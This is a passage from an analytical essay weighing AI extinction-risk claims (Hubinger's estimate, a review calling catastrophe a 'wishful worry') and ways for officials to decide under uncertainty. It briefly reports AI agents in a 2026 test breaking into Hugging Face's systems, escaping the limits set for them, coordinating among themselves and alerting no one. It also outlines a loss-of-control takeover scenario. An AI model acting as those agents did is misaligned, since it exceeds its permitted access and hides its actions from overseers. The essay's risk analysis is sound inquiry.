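In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that Hubinger personally puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. He considered the risk from current models low, but worried that AI would soon begin to improve itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, and become far more capable than people.

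Hubinger's claim is easy to restate because he named an outcome, the death of all humans, and a period that ends in 2036. Interconnects, a blog whose author thinks complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, gives him credit for this, since people often use "existential risk" to mean very different things. But "above 10 percent" gives only a lower limit, so it could mean 11 percent or 60 percent.

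The events that would lead to extinction are much less clear. GDN Online notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) quotes one possible answer from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks people could not recover from losing control once AI systems were smart enough and had enough power over things like data centres, factories and weapons. People would probably have to give the systems much of that power, so this scenario depends on decisions by generals and factory owners as well as on the AI.

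An analyst might therefore list four events: AI speeds up its own development, the result has goals its makers did not intend, it gains enough power to kill everybody, and nobody stops it in time. For all four to have a 10 percent chance of happening, each must have a chance of about 56 percent on average, given the ones before it. Readers can judge whether they believe that. AI might also cause extinction in ways not on the list, which would add to the total.

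The events also call for different methods, and a single percentage hides the differences between them. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so better records could bring that question close to ordinary risk. Whether developers could control a far more capable system is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has such a system to test. How such a system might kill everybody is partly a matter of ignorance.

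Hubinger also did not say what he expected people to do. His estimate might assume that companies carry on as before, or it might already allow for new laws and a slower pace. A binding slowdown should lower his estimate if he assumed no change, but would make little difference if he had already expected one.

Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen* reports the computer scientist Wendy Hall's view that part of the alarm might be publicity, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Coxon's case is weak support for this, since he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger still worked for the company, but his warning seems unlikely to be publicity, because he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

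The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted in SiliconANGLE, proposed a better test, which is whether the risk appears in the document that Anthropic must file before selling shares. A company can be liable for misleading investors in that document, so its statements there should be more informative than a social media post. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, add that insiders have seen models the public has not. That is a good reason to ask the insiders for test results, but their percentages are still not measurements.

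Evidence that should raise the estimate includes AI systems that shorten the time needed to build their successors, and safety training that works on one model but fails on the next, more capable one. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of mid-September, no laboratory had announced a working version of recursive self-improvement, although Anthropic and OpenAI were already automating parts of their model development. Evidence that would lower the estimate includes alignment methods that outside testers find reliable on successively stronger models, a lasting shortage of chips or electricity, and laws that keep AI away from weapons.

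### The reviewers' "wishful worries"

Bareis and colleagues conclude that AI catastrophe is better described as a speculative "wishful worry" than as a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise. This claim is harder to restate than Hubinger's because it has no probability or date. It also combines a judgement about the future with one about priorities. An official might consider a 1 percent chance of extinction speculative but still prioritise it, as governments do with some other unlikely disasters.

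The reviewers say that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and that people can only judge how plausible they are. That places the futures in Stirling's categories of uncertainty or ignorance, where there is no firm basis for assigning a probability, whether high or low. Stirling also warns in *Keep it complex* that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. To rank AI catastrophe below other problems, the reviewers need a reason to think that it is unlikely or that nothing useful can be done about it yet.

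They do suggest one reason, which is that AI depends on material conditions that people who predict its future ignore. They list struggles over chips, financial bubbles, inflation and the costs of climate change, among others. But they do not estimate whether any of these would delay AI by two years or fifty.

The reviewers' conclusion is stronger on who gets hurt. They name people who live with the technology now, including vulnerable groups that the police monitor with AI and societies that depend on privately owned infrastructure. A fair assessment has to include both possible mistakes, since officials may neglect these people if they follow Hubinger and he is wrong, and everybody may be harmed if they follow the reviewers and the reviewers are wrong.

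The reviewers have interests too. They specialise in the social side of technology, the German research ministry funded their work, and they want attention to shift towards the questions their field studies. They declare no competing interests, and nothing suggests that they wrote in bad faith. An analyst should still scrutinise the reviewers as the reviewers scrutinise computer scientists, and check whether they have overlooked technical evidence that their field rarely handles.

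The journal accepted the review in November 2025, eight months before the most important evidence, the break-in at Hugging Face. Pfeiffer and Huo report that AI safety researchers were struck that the agents worked among themselves and alerted no one. The reviewers rightly objected to authors who tied loss of control to machine consciousness, but since July 2026 no author has needed to invoke consciousness to describe agents escaping the limits people set for them.

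The break-in should make the reviewers think one event on the list, machines acting against their makers' intentions, is more plausible. It is much weaker evidence about the other events, since the agents were trying to beat a test and OpenAI's staff stopped them. The reviewers' conclusion would gain support if far more capable agents stayed within their limits for several years, or if a careful study showed that shortages will hold AI back for decades.

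Hubinger and the reviewers are closer on some points than their conclusions suggest, since he also considers the risk from current models low. They disagree mostly about what lies between agents that can break into another company's computers and a system that could kill everybody. An official with money for research should probably spend it on studying that gap.

### Whom to ask

The procedure requires analysts to find people with relevant knowledge, some of whom will not be experts. Stirling points out that early warnings about the ozone layer, mad cow disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals all came from outside formal risk assessment. He also thinks the public has a role even when the probabilities are solid, because measurement cannot settle how to weigh an injury to a child against one to a worker.

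For AI, members of the public could say little about whether recursive self-improvement will work, but a great deal about which decisions they would let a machine make, or how long they would wait for a new medicine if waiting made AI safer. In the example of the official and the new model, they could help decide how bad a year's wait would be, which the official would otherwise have to guess.

Some evidence suggests that involving more people changes decisions. In 1998 an American seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers could not save seed to plant the next year. A small campaign group nicknamed it the Terminator, and Monsanto, which was reportedly about to buy the company, backed down from using it. Jasanoff calls this a popular form of technology assessment. The campaigners asked who would lose, which the official process had failed to do, although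 they had no better estimates of the probabilities than Monsanto did.

Wider discussion can also help inside a committee. Stirling took part in the British government's 2003 scientific review of genetically modified crops, which published its disagreements and gaps in knowledge and gave the crops "neither a red nor a green light". He found that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to win. But the minutes also record covert attempts to damage Stirling's career, and by 2010 the government had not repeated the experiment. Most of this is his own account, and it concerns experts and crops, so it is only weak evidence of how a public panel would handle AI.

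Jasanoff supports participation but is wary of relying on it. People may lack the time or knowledge to take part, and officials often consult them after the important choices have been made. Stirling adds that a panel designed to reach a consensus can suppress disagreement as effectively as a narrow calculation. He prefers panels to set out several options and explain what each would mean for different people.

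### When officials still have to decide

The procedure does not produce a number, which will disappoint an official who has to compare AI with floods and epidemics. Stirling replies that officials can manage without one. The committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons, yet still sets a rate. When he and his colleagues mapped advisers' views on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, immediately saw their value. Interest rates are an easier case than extinction, though, because the committee meets again within weeks and can correct a mistake.

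The procedure also takes time. Stirling suspects that committees might work faster if they recorded their disagreements instead of negotiating a single view, and he may be right. Even so, the procedure suits a legislature better than a security team like OpenAI's, which needed a rule about when to stop its tests.

People who want to prevent a decision can exploit careful questions. In 1998 US senator Richard Shelby added a last-minute amendment to a spending bill, and the amendment gave the public access to data from federally funded research. His immediate target was a Harvard study of air pollution, which the government had used to justify strict new limits on fine particles. Jasanoff treats the amendment as an example of openness used as a political weapon, since anyone who disliked a regulation could now look for faults in the science behind it. A company that disliked a safety law could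 use consultation in the same way, by asking for one more round. Setting a deadline at the start, and saying what will happen if there is no agreement by then, would make this harder.

The decision is hardest when a small chance of an enormous loss remains after all the questions have been asked. In the official's decision about the new model, waiting was cheaper if the chance of danger was above about 2.2 percent. If releasing a dangerous model would cost 500 trillion dollars instead of 500 billion, that threshold falls to about 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. Nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below such a small figure, so testing the guesses no longer helps.

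*Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that policymakers almost always have some probabilities and should use weak ones if they have nothing better. If he is right, Stirling's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. Roser has a point, since an official who refuses to guess will still act as though some guess were true. But Stirling accepts guesses; he objects to presenting one as the answer when other careful people would make a different one.

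Others would rely on precaution. *The Idea of Precaution* examines the view that people have a duty to prevent or limit possible damage even when they know only that its probability is above zero. Stirling (2016) defends precaution against critics who call it irrational and hostile to innovation. Precaution is often sensible when waiting does little harm, but it helps less when waiting is also dangerous. Suppose that holding back one company's model would let a more careless rival build a stronger one first. The chance of disaster is then above zero whichever way the official decides, so the official still has to compare two weak guesses.
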